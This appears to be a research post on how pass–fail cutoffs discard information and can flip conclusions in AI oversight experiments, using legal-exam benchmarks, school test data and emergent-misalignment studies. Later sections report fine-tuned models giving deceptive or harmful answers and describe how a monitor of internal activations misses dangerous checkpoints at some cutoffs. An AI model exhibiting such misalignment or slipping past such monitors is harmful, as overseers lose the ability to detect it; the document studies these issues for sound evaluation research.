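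Croux and Dehon (2010), in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, give the exact variances. They study a statistic called the quadrant correlation. To calculate it, a researcher cuts both variables at their medians and subtracts the share of cases that fall on opposite sides from the share that fall on the same side. For an overseer, this is just verdict accuracy on another scale: double the accuracy and subtract 1. A sine function converts it back into an estimate of the ordinary correlation, and the efficiency of that estimate is

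(1 − *r*²) / [π²/4 − arcsin²(*r*)]

For a correlation near zero this gives 0.41, in line with Cohen's figure. It drops to 0.34 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.22 for 0.8, and approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1. When an overseer's scores track the experts' grades closely, the outputs lie almost on a straight line, so even a modest sample can measure the correlation very precisely. Pass–fail verdicts lose much of that precision because they show only whether each verdict matches its label. Croux and Dehon checked this with 10,000 simulated samples of 200 cases each and a true correlation of 0.8. The estimates based on the double cut had a mean squared error more than four times that of the ordinary correlation.

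This is awkward for oversight research because better protocols bring the overseer closer to the experts. Comparing two protocols on accuracy therefore discards more information the better the protocols are.

In the running example, the assistant raises the correlation from 0.6 to 0.7, and accuracy at a cutoff of 6 from 70.5% to 74.7%. Suppose the experimenter uses a separate set of outputs for each protocol and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The number of outputs per protocol is then

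(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.705 × 0.295 + 0.747 × 0.253) / (0.747 − 0.705)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The fraction is the random variation in the two accuracies divided by the square of the difference between them.

To compare the correlations directly, the experimenter can apply Fisher's transformation, ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) whatever the true correlation is. It is 0.693 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.867 for 0.7, so the number of outputs per protocol is

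3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.867 − 0.693)² ≈ 520

An experimenter who reports accuracy needs 3.4 times as many expert-graded outputs to reach the same conclusion as one who uses the graded scores. The ratio is even higher at a cutoff of 8.

| Comparison | Without assistant | With assistant | Outputs needed per protocol | Chance of detection with 200 per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.70 | about 520 | 41% |
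| Accuracy, cutoff of 6 | 70.5% | 74.7% | about 1,770 | 16% |
| Accuracy, cutoff of 8 | 82.8% | 85.1% | about 4,000 | 10% |

Expert grades are expensive, so many experimenters will have closer to 200 outputs than 2,000. With 200 per protocol, an experimenter who cuts at 6 will most likely find no significant difference and may conclude that the assistant doesn't help. In the rare case that the experimenter finds a significant gain, it will be at least twice the true one, because a difference in accuracy has to reach about 8.7 percentage points to be significant at this sample size and the true difference is 4.2 points.

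These numbers assume that the two protocols are tested on separate outputs. If the overseer judges the same outputs under both, as in the running example, some of the random variation cancels and both analyses need fewer outputs. The reduction depends on how similar the overseer's errors are under the two protocols, which the experimenter usually learns only from a pilot. An experimenter who has to report a pass rate can estimate it from the full grades and recover much of the lost precision.

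### When nearly every output fails

The efficiency given by the formula approaches zero as the cutoff moves towards either end of the scale. With a cutoff of 10 in the running example, only four or five of the 200 outputs would pass, and the experimenter could learn how the overseer treats acceptable outputs only from those.

If no output reaches the cutoff, pass–fail verdicts cannot distinguish the protocols. Verdict accuracy is then just the share of outputs that the overseer rejects, so the harshest overseer gets the highest score. Balanced accuracy and *d*′ cannot be calculated, because both require the share of acceptable outputs that the overseer passes, and there are no acceptable outputs. The reference grades might still range from 1 to 7, and an experimenter who kept them could see which protocol helped the overseer rank the outputs correctly. Pass–fail verdicts also fail to distinguish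 the protocols when every output reaches the cutoff.

This is a realistic worry for oversight experiments because researchers are most interested in tasks at the edge of what models can do, where a strict standard may leave few passes. The pass rate is also hard to predict before the experts start grading.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports average scores and pass rates for 12 AI systems. Each system wrote solutions to 581 published exam cases, except for a few that safety filters blocked. An AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored every solution out of 100, and 50 was enough to pass. The rows below show two pairs of systems, and the gap in average score is almost the same in both pairs.

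| System | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.7 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.8 | 13% |
| Llama-4 | 36.1 | 4% |

A score gap of 3.8 points near the pass mark becomes a gap of 16 percentage points in the pass rate, while a gap of 3.7 points further below it becomes 9. Pass rates near zero also vary less by chance, which partly makes up for the smaller gap, but the efficiency formula accounts for both effects, and the loss of information still grows with distance below the pass mark. On a second set of 15 newly written cases, GPT-5.4 passed every case with an average score of 66.6. A better system could have averaged 80 on those cases and had the same pass rate.

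Kyomuhangi and colleagues found the same pattern in maps of anaemia and stunted growth in Africa. Health researchers often make such maps by labelling each person as above or below a diagnostic threshold and modelling the labels. This method lost the most information when the share of people with the condition was close to 0% or 100%, and it could also erase fine local detail from the map.

### Do noisy grades justify a cutoff?

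People who defend the cutoff often argue that the grades are too rough to justify keeping the full scale. If experts cannot reliably tell a 7 from an 8, they say, treating the two alike removes noise and keeps the real differences in quality.

German law exam marks would be good candidates for conversion to pass–fail verdicts. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders each marked the same 15 exams on the official scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks were within a point of the exam's mean.

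But applying a cutoff does not remove this kind of noise. Suppose that careless grading in the running example raises the standard deviation of the grades from 2 to 2.5. To detect a half-point difference between two models, the experimenter then needs about 390 outputs per model with full grades, up from 250. With a cutoff at the mean, the number rises from 395 to about 615. Noise raises both numbers by the same proportion, and the cutoff still discards 36% of the information in the noisy grades. Averaging over many outputs already reduces the effect of random error, but a small error can turn a pass into a fail for an output near the cutoff.

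Cohen pointed out in 1983 that random error weakens a correlation, and that the cut then weakens it further by adding what he called "errors of discreteness". In the mapping problem that Kyomuhangi and colleagues studied, noise increased the proportion of information that the cut discarded. At the highest noise level they considered, the cut discarded more than 65% of the information wherever they placed it.

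*ResearchRubrics* suggested that experts find fine distinctions impossible for one task. If so, that is a reason to give them a shorter scale, but not to convert grades they have already given into pass–fail verdicts.

### Grades that do not follow a bell curve

The shape of the grades matters more than their noise. The derivation above works for any smooth distribution if the height of the bell curve is replaced by *f*(*c*), the density of grades at the cutoff *c*:

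efficiency = σ² *f*(*c*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

A cutoff works well when many grades are close to it, because a small improvement then carries many outputs across. Full grades work well when there are few extreme values, which make an average unstable. With a cutoff at the median, the formula gives the pass rate an efficiency of 0.64 relative to the average grade if the grades follow a bell curve. If they are spread evenly over the scale (a uniform distribution), the figure is 1/3, which is equivalent to discarding two thirds of the sample. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle and long tails, the pass rate is twice as efficient as the average grade.

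Grades might have long tails if experts gave most outputs nearly the same grade and a few outputs very different ones. Even then, a rank test such as the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the grades, is safer than cutting. Its efficiency is 1.5 for the Laplace distribution, 1 for the uniform one and 0.95 for the bell curve. It therefore achieves half of the gain from cutting when the tails are long and loses almost nothing with the other two distributions. Cutting is riskier because the experimenter would have to know the shape of the grades in advance.

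The same question comes up for correlations, where a few absurd grades can badly distort the ordinary coefficient. Croux and Dehon simulated samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.8 and replaced 5% of the cases with two kinds of outlier. They compared the ordinary correlation and the double cut with Kendall's correlation, which depends only on how often two sets of scores put a pair of cases in the same order. The figures are mean squared errors multiplied by the sample size, so lower is better.

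| Outliers | Ordinary correlation | Kendall's correlation | Double cut at the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 5%, extreme | 60.48 | 2.39 | 1.67 |
| 5%, hidden | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The extreme outliers were five standard deviations above the mean on one variable and five below it on the other. The double cut was the best of the three with these outliers, but in the running example such an output would need an overseer score of 16 and an expert grade of −4, which are impossible on a scale from 0 to 10. The hidden outliers had ordinary values on both variables but the wrong relationship between them, as might happen if someone attached a few grades to the wrong outputs. With these, the double cut was the worst of the three, and Kendall's correlation was slightly better than the ordinary one. Hidden outliers seem much more likely than extreme ones on a bounded scale.

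Another exception occurs when experts give nearly every output either full marks or none, as the judges did for *FactoryBench*'s questions about diagnosing faults. A cutoff between those extremes discards little information because most grades on each side of it are the same.

All of these efficiencies also assume that a better protocol shifts the whole distribution of grades. A protocol could instead make the outputs more consistent without changing the average. In a comment on Erik's post, a reader named Mathias describes two groups with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2. A cutoff at −0.5 puts 31% of the first group below it and 40% of the second. An experimenter who compared only averages would miss this difference in pass rates.

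Mathias considers such a difference spurious, at least if the question is about averages. Erik replies that this depends on the context. For AI outputs, the difference could be real and important, since a model that occasionally produces something terrible may be worse than its average suggests. Comparing the spread of the grades as well as their average addresses this without a cutoff.

### A correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60

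Experimenters who report both a graded measure and a pass–fail measure usually find that the pass–fail measure is lower. The cutoff can cause a drop by itself, so they should work out how large that drop would be before concluding that the overseer ranks outputs well but struggles with the pass–fail decision, which is the one that matters.

*BenGER* compares an AI judge with reviewers on both graded scores and pass–fail verdicts. Nagl and colleagues chose 45 solutions to the 15 new cases, three for each case: one by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it and one by an AI system alone. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average. When Nagl and colleagues converted both to pass or fail, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.60.

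When half of the solutions pass under each set of scores, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1. Kappa then equals the quadrant correlation, which is 0.55 when the ordinary correlation is 0.76. An AI judge with no particular weakness at the pass mark should therefore have a kappa of about 0.55, and this judge's kappa was slightly higher.

German law sets the pass mark in *BenGER* at 4 points out of 18, which corresponds to 50 of the 100 raw points, rather than at the median. This makes little difference to the prediction. The judge passed 77% of all the human solutions in the benchmark. If the judge and the human graders had each passed that share of the 45 solutions, the expected kappa would be about 0.52. With only 45 solutions, the observed kappa is uncertain by at least 0.2 in either direction, so it may be slightly higher than predicted only by chance. There is no sign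 in these results that the judge had particular trouble deciding who passes.

Nagl and colleagues had a good reason to report kappa, since a correlation cannot show whether a judge is consistently too strict. Their judge scored only 0.01 raw points below the reviewers on average, so it did not have this problem. A kappa of 0.35 with the same correlation would have been a warning that the judge might be too strict.

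With cutoffs at the median, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a kappa of 0.33, 0.7 to 0.49 and 0.9 to 0.71. This conversion helps explain *RECITE*'s drop from 0.694 on the graded scale to 0.292 on the binary question. If the graded figure behaves roughly like a correlation, a median cutoff would lower it to about 0.49, which is within the margin of error of the binary result.

*BenGER* also provides a rough check of the efficiency formula on real grades. The 65 solutions people wrote without AI averaged 50.0 points, and 52% passed. The 155 written with AI averaged 65.7, and 88% passed. The published margins of error imply that the gap between the groups is about 7.4 standard errors in average score and about 5.4 in pass rate. Squaring the ratio of the second figure to the first gives an efficiency of 0.53, so the pass–fail labels carried about half as much information about the difference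 between the groups as the scores did. This calculation treats the solutions as independent, although many participants wrote several. Even so, the result is close to what the theory predicts for a pass mark at the mean of one group and about one standard deviation below the mean of the other.

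## How the choice of cutoff can change the conclusion

When the direction of a difference depends on the cutoff, two experimenters can choose different cutoffs for the same grades and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Collecting more grades can make up for the information lost by applying a cutoff, but it doesn't solve this problem.

### When the order of two pass rates cannot change

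Suppose experts grade outputs from two models, A and B. Let S(*c*) be the share of a model's outputs graded *c* or above, which is its pass rate at a cutoff of *c*. Model A never has the lower pass rate if

S_A(*c*) ≥ S_B(*c*) for every *c*

A's pass rate is at least as high as B's at every cutoff, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. Changing the cutoff can make the difference larger or smaller but can't reverse it.

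A model with a higher average grade than another can still have a lower pass rate at some cutoffs. If experts grade in whole points from 0 to 10, a model's average grade is the sum of its pass rates at the ten cutoffs from 1 to 10, because an output graded 7, for example, passes at the seven cutoffs from 1 to 7. The model with the higher average must therefore have a higher pass rate at one or more cutoffs, and those leads can outweigh lower pass rates at others.

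For bell-shaped grades, dominance requires equal spread. If the standard deviations differ, the two curves always cross once. Consider a steady model whose outputs have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic model whose outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. (These are rescaled grades, so 0 is an ordinary output, not a worthless one.)

| Cutoff | Steady model passes | Erratic model passes |
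|---|---|---|
| −1 | 86% | 76% |
| 0 | 54% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | 3% | 8% |

The steady model looks better at a cutoff of 0, and the erratic one looks better at 1. Their pass rates are equal where the cutoff is the same number of standard deviations above both means, at (0.1 × 1.4 − 0 × 1)/(1.4 − 1) = 0.35. The erratic model produces more excellent outputs and more terrible ones, but the pass rate at a single cutoff shows only one of these differences.

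Establishing a reversal like this takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the models, the experimenter would need about 2,500 outputs per model at a cutoff of 0 and about 900 at a cutoff of 1. With 200 per model, the two curves might not cross in the sample even though they cross in reality, or they might cross by chance when one model is better at every cutoff.

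### How accuracy can favour either overseer

In the running example, the overseers' ranking by verdict accuracy can't reverse in this way. The grades and scores follow bell curves and the overseer's cutoff always matches the experts', so the assisted overseer, which has the higher correlation, is more accurate at every cutoff. This result depends on the assistant improving the overseer's judgment evenly across the scale, but a real overseer may be good at one end and poor at the other.

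Suppose experts grade 200 outputs from 1 to 5, with 40 outputs at each grade. One overseer, the flaw-spotter, correctly scores the outputs graded 1 or 2 but gives all the others a 4, because it can't tell adequate work from excellent work. A second overseer, the connoisseur, correctly scores the outputs graded 4 or 5 but gives all the others a 2. The experimenter applies the same cutoff to the experts' grades and to each overseer's scores.

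| Cutoff | Flaw-spotter's accuracy | Connoisseur's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |

At a cutoff of 4, the flaw-spotter mistakenly passes the 40 outputs graded 3. At 5, it fails everything, including the 40 outputs that should pass. The connoisseur makes the same number of mistakes at the two lower cutoffs.

The correlation with the experts' grades is 0.89 for both overseers, so it can't distinguish them either. Each is one point off on 80 of the 200 outputs. To learn what each overseer is good at, an experimenter has to look at its scores for each grade.

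The choice of cutoff could easily affect which oversight protocol looks better. A critic who points out blunders might mainly help a judge reject the worst outputs, while a tutor who explains what good work looks like might mainly help the judge recognise the best ones. The critic would then look better with a cutoff of 3, and the tutor with a cutoff of 4.

### Equal improvements that look unequal

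When one distribution dominates another, no cutoff can reverse the direction of the difference, but the size of the difference can still mislead. Suppose a new training method raises a weaker model's average grade from 0 to 0.5 and a stronger model's from 1 to 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| | Cutoff of 0 | Cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% → 69% (+19 points) | 16% → 31% (+15 points) |
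| Stronger model | 84% → 93% (+9 points) | 50% → 69% (+19 points) |

The method helps both models equally, but with a cutoff of 0 it seems to help the weaker model twice as much as the stronger one, and with a cutoff of 1 it seems to help the stronger model more. This happens because a pass rate rises fastest when many outputs score just below the cutoff, and the weaker model's scores cluster around 0 while the stronger model's cluster around 1.

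In *BenGER*'s legal exams, nearly equal gaps in average score became very unequal gaps in the pass rate. A cutoff is especially likely to distort claims about who benefits most, because they compare one group's gain with another's. An experimenter might report that an AI assistant mainly helps novices, or that debate works better with stronger models, when the groups differ only in how far their scores are from the cutoff.

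If grades follow bell curves with equal spread, converting each pass rate to a position on the standard bell curve undoes the distortion and gives an improvement of exactly 0.5 in all four cells of the table. But an experimenter who has only the pass rates can't check whether the grades follow such curves.

### The same problem in school tests

Education researchers learned this from proficiency rates, the shares of students who score above a cutoff on a state or national test. From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act made these rates the main measure of American schools.

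In *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs of Test-Score Distributions*, Paul Holland (2002) distinguished two ways to describe a gap between groups of students. One is the difference in the share of each group scoring above a cutoff. The other is the difference in scores at the same rank within each group, such as the median. The first depends heavily on the cutoff, so a gap in proficiency rates can change quite differently from the gap in scores.

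In *The Problem With "Proficiency"*, Andrew Ho (2008) argued that proficiency rates give an unrepresentative picture of trends, of gaps between groups and of changes in those gaps. The distortion is hard to predict or correct without other information about the scores. Ho also warned that proficiency rates reward schools for raising scores near the cutoff but not for improvement elsewhere. A developer who trained a model to maximise a pass rate would have the same incentive.

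Mathematics results for nine- and ten-year-olds in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, are a real example of a conclusion that reverses with the cutoff. Between 1990 and 2007, the average score rose from about 220 points to 248 for White students and from about 188 to 222 for Black students. The programme reports the share of students who reach each of two cutoffs, Basic (214 points) and Proficient (249).

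| Gap between white and Black students | 1990 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | about 32 points | about 26 points |
| Share at or above Basic | about 42 percentage points | about 27 |
| Share at or above Proficient | about 15 percentage points | about 36 |

The gap shrank by a third when measured by the Basic cutoff but more than doubled when measured by the Proficient cutoff, because both groups improved and moved past the cutoffs at different times. In 1990, the Basic cutoff lay between the two groups' averages and so separated them sharply, while very few students in either group reached Proficient. By 2007, both averages were above Basic, and about half of white students reached Proficient.

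AI models also improve quickly each year. A fixed cutoff may separate two models well today, but a year later both may score above it. The gap in their pass rates would then close even if the gap in quality remained.

### Different misalignment rates from the same answers

The best AI evidence on how the choice of cutoff can change the conclusion comes from research on emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

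In these studies, a judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The studies measure the fine-tuned model rather than test an overseer, but the researchers still have to choose a cutoff, as an oversight experimenter with graded outputs does. Because they keep the original scores, they can easily try other cutoffs.

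*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers in several ways. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether an answer exactly at the cutoff counted as misaligned. Because that range combines both choices, it doesn't show how much the rule for answers at the cutoff matters by itself.

The exact cutoff can matter a great deal when a judge favours certain scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a misalignment rate with a cutoff of 30 mostly counted how often the judge gave one particular score. If a judge often gives a score of 30, "below 30" and "30 or below" can give very different misalignment rates, while moving the cutoff from 31 to 39 may change nothing.

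The coherence rule has the same weakness. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes answers that score exactly 50 for coherence, but Nadaf includes them. Judging instructions of this kind can define 50 as an answer that sort of makes sense but seems confused, so 50 is probably a common score.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, discussed below, avoids the problem by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This gives values such as 31.7, so fewer answers sit exactly on a cutoff.

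Moving the cutoff can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined how training models to be consistent affects existing misalignment. The researchers applied five cutoffs, from 20 to 40, to the stored scores for 75 training runs. The direction of the effect was consistent in 74 runs at a cutoff of 20 and 72 runs at 40, but the average reduction in the misalignment rate grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

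The effect might seem negligible from the first figure alone but substantial from the second. Together, the figures show that about three quarters of the reduction at a cutoff of 40 came from answers that scored between 20 and 40. The researchers suggest that the training removes unstable misalignment but leaves deeply entrenched misalignment mostly intact. That is possible, but the reduction below 20 could also be small because few answers scored that low to begin with. Comparing the proportional reductions at each cutoff would help distinguish these explanations.

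### A ranking that survived fifteen pairs of cutoffs

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a more thorough check. They built EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 questions that covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured how much each behaviour increased. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift was

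(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer became misaligned. The ranking of models by average shift runs from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

They then repeated the analysis with alignment cutoffs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and coherence cutoffs of 30, 50 and 70, which gives fifteen combinations. The rank correlation with the original order averaged 0.984 and was never below 0.976. In ten of the fifteen combinations, two neighbouring models swapped places and the other six kept their ranks, which gives a correlation of 0.976.

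All the swaps were among four models in the middle, whose average shifts were between 0.197 and 0.236. The pair that swapped most often was Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, with shifts of 0.220 and 0.217. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so Domingues and colleagues had already treated them as tied. The two most susceptible models and the two least susceptible ones never changed rank.

A rank correlation can stay high even when the shifts change a lot, so they also calculated how much each model's average shift varied across the combinations. The standard deviation was between 3% and 12% of the mean for seven of the models. It was 63% for Qwen3.8-27B, but that percentage means little because the model's average shift was almost zero.

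This is good evidence that the usual cutoffs did not create the ranking. However, the conditions favoured a stable ranking, because the models at the top and bottom were far apart and averaging over eight behaviours and thirteen datasets smooths out local effects of a cutoff. If an oversight experiment has only one set of outputs and compares two protocols whose results are as close as those of the two Gemma models, the winner could easily depend on the cutoff. The check also covered only the overall ranking, so it doesn't rule out larger changes for a single behaviour or dataset.

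The choice of questions seems to have mattered more than the choice of cutoff. When Domingues and colleagues compared their benchmark, EMERGE, with eight questions from the original research, using the same judges and cutoffs, the two measures ranked 21% of pairs of fine-tuning datasets in opposite orders. The questions may not explain all of this disagreement, because the older measure counts all misaligned answers after fine-tuning, while EMERGE measures the increase.

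### A second cutoff on the misalignment rate

Some experimenters use two cutoffs, one to label each answer and another to turn the share of bad answers into a verdict on the whole model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* to test a monitor that predicts misalignment from a model's internal activity. They saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning and asked each checkpoint 72 questions. They labelled an answer misaligned if its alignment score was below 30, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned.

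They chose a cutoff of 6% after trying thirteen cutoffs on 624 checkpoints. The table shows five of those cutoffs. "Missed" is the share of dangerous checkpoints for which the monitor raised no alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of safe checkpoints for which it did.

| Dangerous if the rate exceeds | Dangerous checkpoints | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 402 | 14.9% | 17.6% |
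| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 114 | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 13 | 84.6% | 0.2% |

The models are the same in every row, but the number of checkpoints counted as dangerous falls from 402 to 13. The monitor is nearly useless in the last row, where it misses 11 of the 13. Its plain accuracy there would still be about 98%, higher than the 96% at a cutoff of 6%, because almost every checkpoint counts as safe.

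If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint needs four misaligned answers to exceed a 5% cutoff and five to exceed a 6% cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 5% to 6% nearly halves the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor misses. Such a large change from a difference of one answer suggests that neither miss rate is very stable.

Nghiem and colleagues compared the values using a score that combines missed checkpoints and false alarms, giving more weight to avoiding false alarms. By this measure 5% was slightly better (93.6% against 93.4%), but they preferred 6% because the monitor then missed fewer dangerous checkpoints. They also note that 6% lies between the 1.4% they attribute to noise in models that had not been fine-tuned and the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes obvious.

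They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, which they had not used to choose the cutoff. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms for 2.0% of the safe ones. Testing on new data keeps a lucky choice of cutoff from inflating these figures. But the same 6% cutoff determines both when the monitor raises an alarm and which checkpoints count as dangerous, so choosing it partly by how well the monitor performs means choosing a definition of danger that favors the monitor.

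The labels were at least stable when the researchers changed the judge. They had both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers from the final checkpoints of 36 runs. The two judges' verdicts on individual answers often differed, with a kappa of 0.69 at the cutoff of 30, but their scores led to the same checkpoints being labeled dangerous. Errors on single answers matter less after averaging, as long as the average isn't close to the second cutoff.

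Some models score close to the cutoff. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a harmless dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Lowering the cutoff by one percentage point, from 6% to 5%, would change that model's label from safe to dangerous. The two studies used different procedures, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

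### Which answers count in the denominator

Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which a judge may give a low alignment score. The coherence rule keeps these answers from counting as misaligned. It also removes them from the total, so the misalignment rate is a share of the coherent answers only, and this can change which model looks worse.

Suppose two fine-tuned models each give 100 answers. The first gives 90 coherent answers, of which 12 are misaligned, and the second gives 60, of which 10 are misaligned.

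| | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 coherent answers | 12% | 13.3% |
| 60 coherent answers | 10% | 16.7% |

The second model gives fewer harmful answers but has the higher misalignment rate. Both calculations are legitimate. Dividing by all answers measures how often a user would receive a coherent harmful answer, while dividing by only the coherent answers measures how often the model is harmful when it makes sense.

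Differences in coherence of this size do occur in the EMERGE results, where the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, but by less than one point for Gemma-4-31B. Domingues and colleagues warn that the remaining coherent answers may not be representative of the rest. The total also depends on how refusals are counted. They keep refusals in the denominator for behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, where refusing is the right response, but leave them out for behaviours such as hallucination, where a refusal contains nothing to check.

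Excluding incoherent answers can also push a checkpoint over a second cutoff. Four misaligned answers out of 72 are 5.6%, which is safe under Nghiem and colleagues' rule. If six of the other answers were excluded as incoherent, the same four would be 6.1% of the remaining 66, and the checkpoint would count as dangerous.

The coherence rule can exclude nearly everything, as an experiment by Nadaf shows. Nadaf added a pattern associated with a reckless persona to an ordinary model's internal activity at increasing strengths, and collected 700 answers to 83 questions at each strength.

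| Strength | Coherent answers | Average alignment score | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 79.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 61.5 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 98% | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 7.0 | 5.4% |

At a strength of 0.50, the model had almost stopped producing coherent answers, so the similar misalignment rates at 0.50 and 0.20 do not mean that the two strengths are about equally harmless. Nadaf says that the rates at such high strengths are not comparable with the others, and decided before the experiment to estimate the trend only from strengths up to 0.30.

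Researchers also use different coherence cutoffs. *Conditional misalignment* normally uses 50, but in one variant it uses 99 to keep only answers that are clearly coherent. Before applying either cutoff, it removes some answers that belong to the training task, such as code from models trained on code and recipes from models trained on fish recipes. Each step is reasonable, but misalignment rates from different studies can't safely be compared unless the studies used the same steps.

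The averaging method also affects the result. Using the same answers and cutoffs, Nadaf calculated one fine-tuned model's misalignment rate as 27.7% by averaging the rates for each question, and as 23.0% by pooling all the answers. The rates differ because the model answered some questions 50 times and others only four times, and pooling gives more weight to the questions it answered more often.

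### Choosing the cutoff that looks best

An experimenter who tries several cutoffs and reports the most impressive result will often find a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two models are equally good and their grades have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the running example. A test at one cutoff has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the experimenter compares pass rates at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the chance that at least one difference is significant rises to about 18%. With every cutoff from 3 to 9, it is about 24%.

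If the tests were independent, these figures would be higher, at 23% for five tests and 30% for seven. Neighbouring cutoffs give similar results because most outputs get the same label at both. For example, only the outputs graded between 6 and 7, about a fifth of the total, pass at 6 and fail at 7.

A finer scale has more possible cutoffs, which gives researchers more chances to find one that changes the conclusion. Medical researchers often look for the "optimal" cutoff on a measurement such as a tumour marker, meaning the one with the smallest *p*-value. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors* that this search raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to around 40%. It also exaggerates real effects, because it tends to select cutoffs at which chance has made the difference larger.

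This can happen even when the experimenter is honest. Someone who tries a cutoff of 7, finds that few outputs pass and switches to 6 has made a sensible adjustment. But if the switch also depends on whether the result at 7 was interesting, the reported *p*-value is no longer correct. The experimenter can also search through other choices, including the overseer's cutoff, the treatment of scores on the boundary and the coherence rule.

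Nghiem and colleagues give an example of how to report a cutoff search honestly. They trained their monitor on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested it on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With the alarm cutoff at 6%, one version of the monitor missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. A cutoff of 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 38.2% without adding a false alarm. They found this cutoff using the test answers, so they call the result diagnostic and say this isn't a valid way to set the cutoff in practice. The result still suggests that the cutoff caused part of the failure, because the monitor ranked the checkpoints fairly well.

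An experimenter who has already searched for a cutoff can correct for the search with a permutation test. This involves shuffling the labels that show which model produced each output, repeating the entire search on the shuffled data and recording the most impressive result. After a few thousand shuffles, the proportion of these results that are at least as impressive as the real one is a valid *p*-value for the whole search, as long as the outputs are independent. The test doesn't correct the exaggerated estimate of the effect, so the experimenter has to estimate the effect again on new outputs.

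### Fixing one cutoff and reporting the others

The simplest protection is to choose the cutoff before seeing how the protocols or models compare. The experimenter should also decide in advance whether a score exactly on the cutoff passes, which outputs to exclude and what the denominator is. Experimenters who need data to choose a sensible cutoff can use a separate pilot sample, as Nghiem and colleagues did with 624 checkpoints.

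Following an established convention has a similar effect. Researchers who use 30 and 50 because earlier studies did are less likely to be suspected of picking those numbers to suit their results. But neither a plan nor a convention makes the conclusion less sensitive to the cutoff. If the experimenter comparing the steady and erratic models had committed to a cutoff of 0 in advance, the steady model would have won fairly, but nobody would have learned that the erratic model wins at a cutoff of 1.

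In a cutoff sweep, the experimenter repeats the analysis at every plausible cutoff and reports all the results. This takes almost no extra work if the original scores have been kept. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for example, did not have to rerun its judge. For the steady and erratic models, the sweep would show differences of about +10, +4, 0, −5 and −5 percentage points, and a reader could see that the ranking depends on the cutoff.

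The plan also needs to specify the range of cutoffs to test, since an experimenter could otherwise leave out those at which the result reverses. Cutoffs that almost every output passes or fails add little information.

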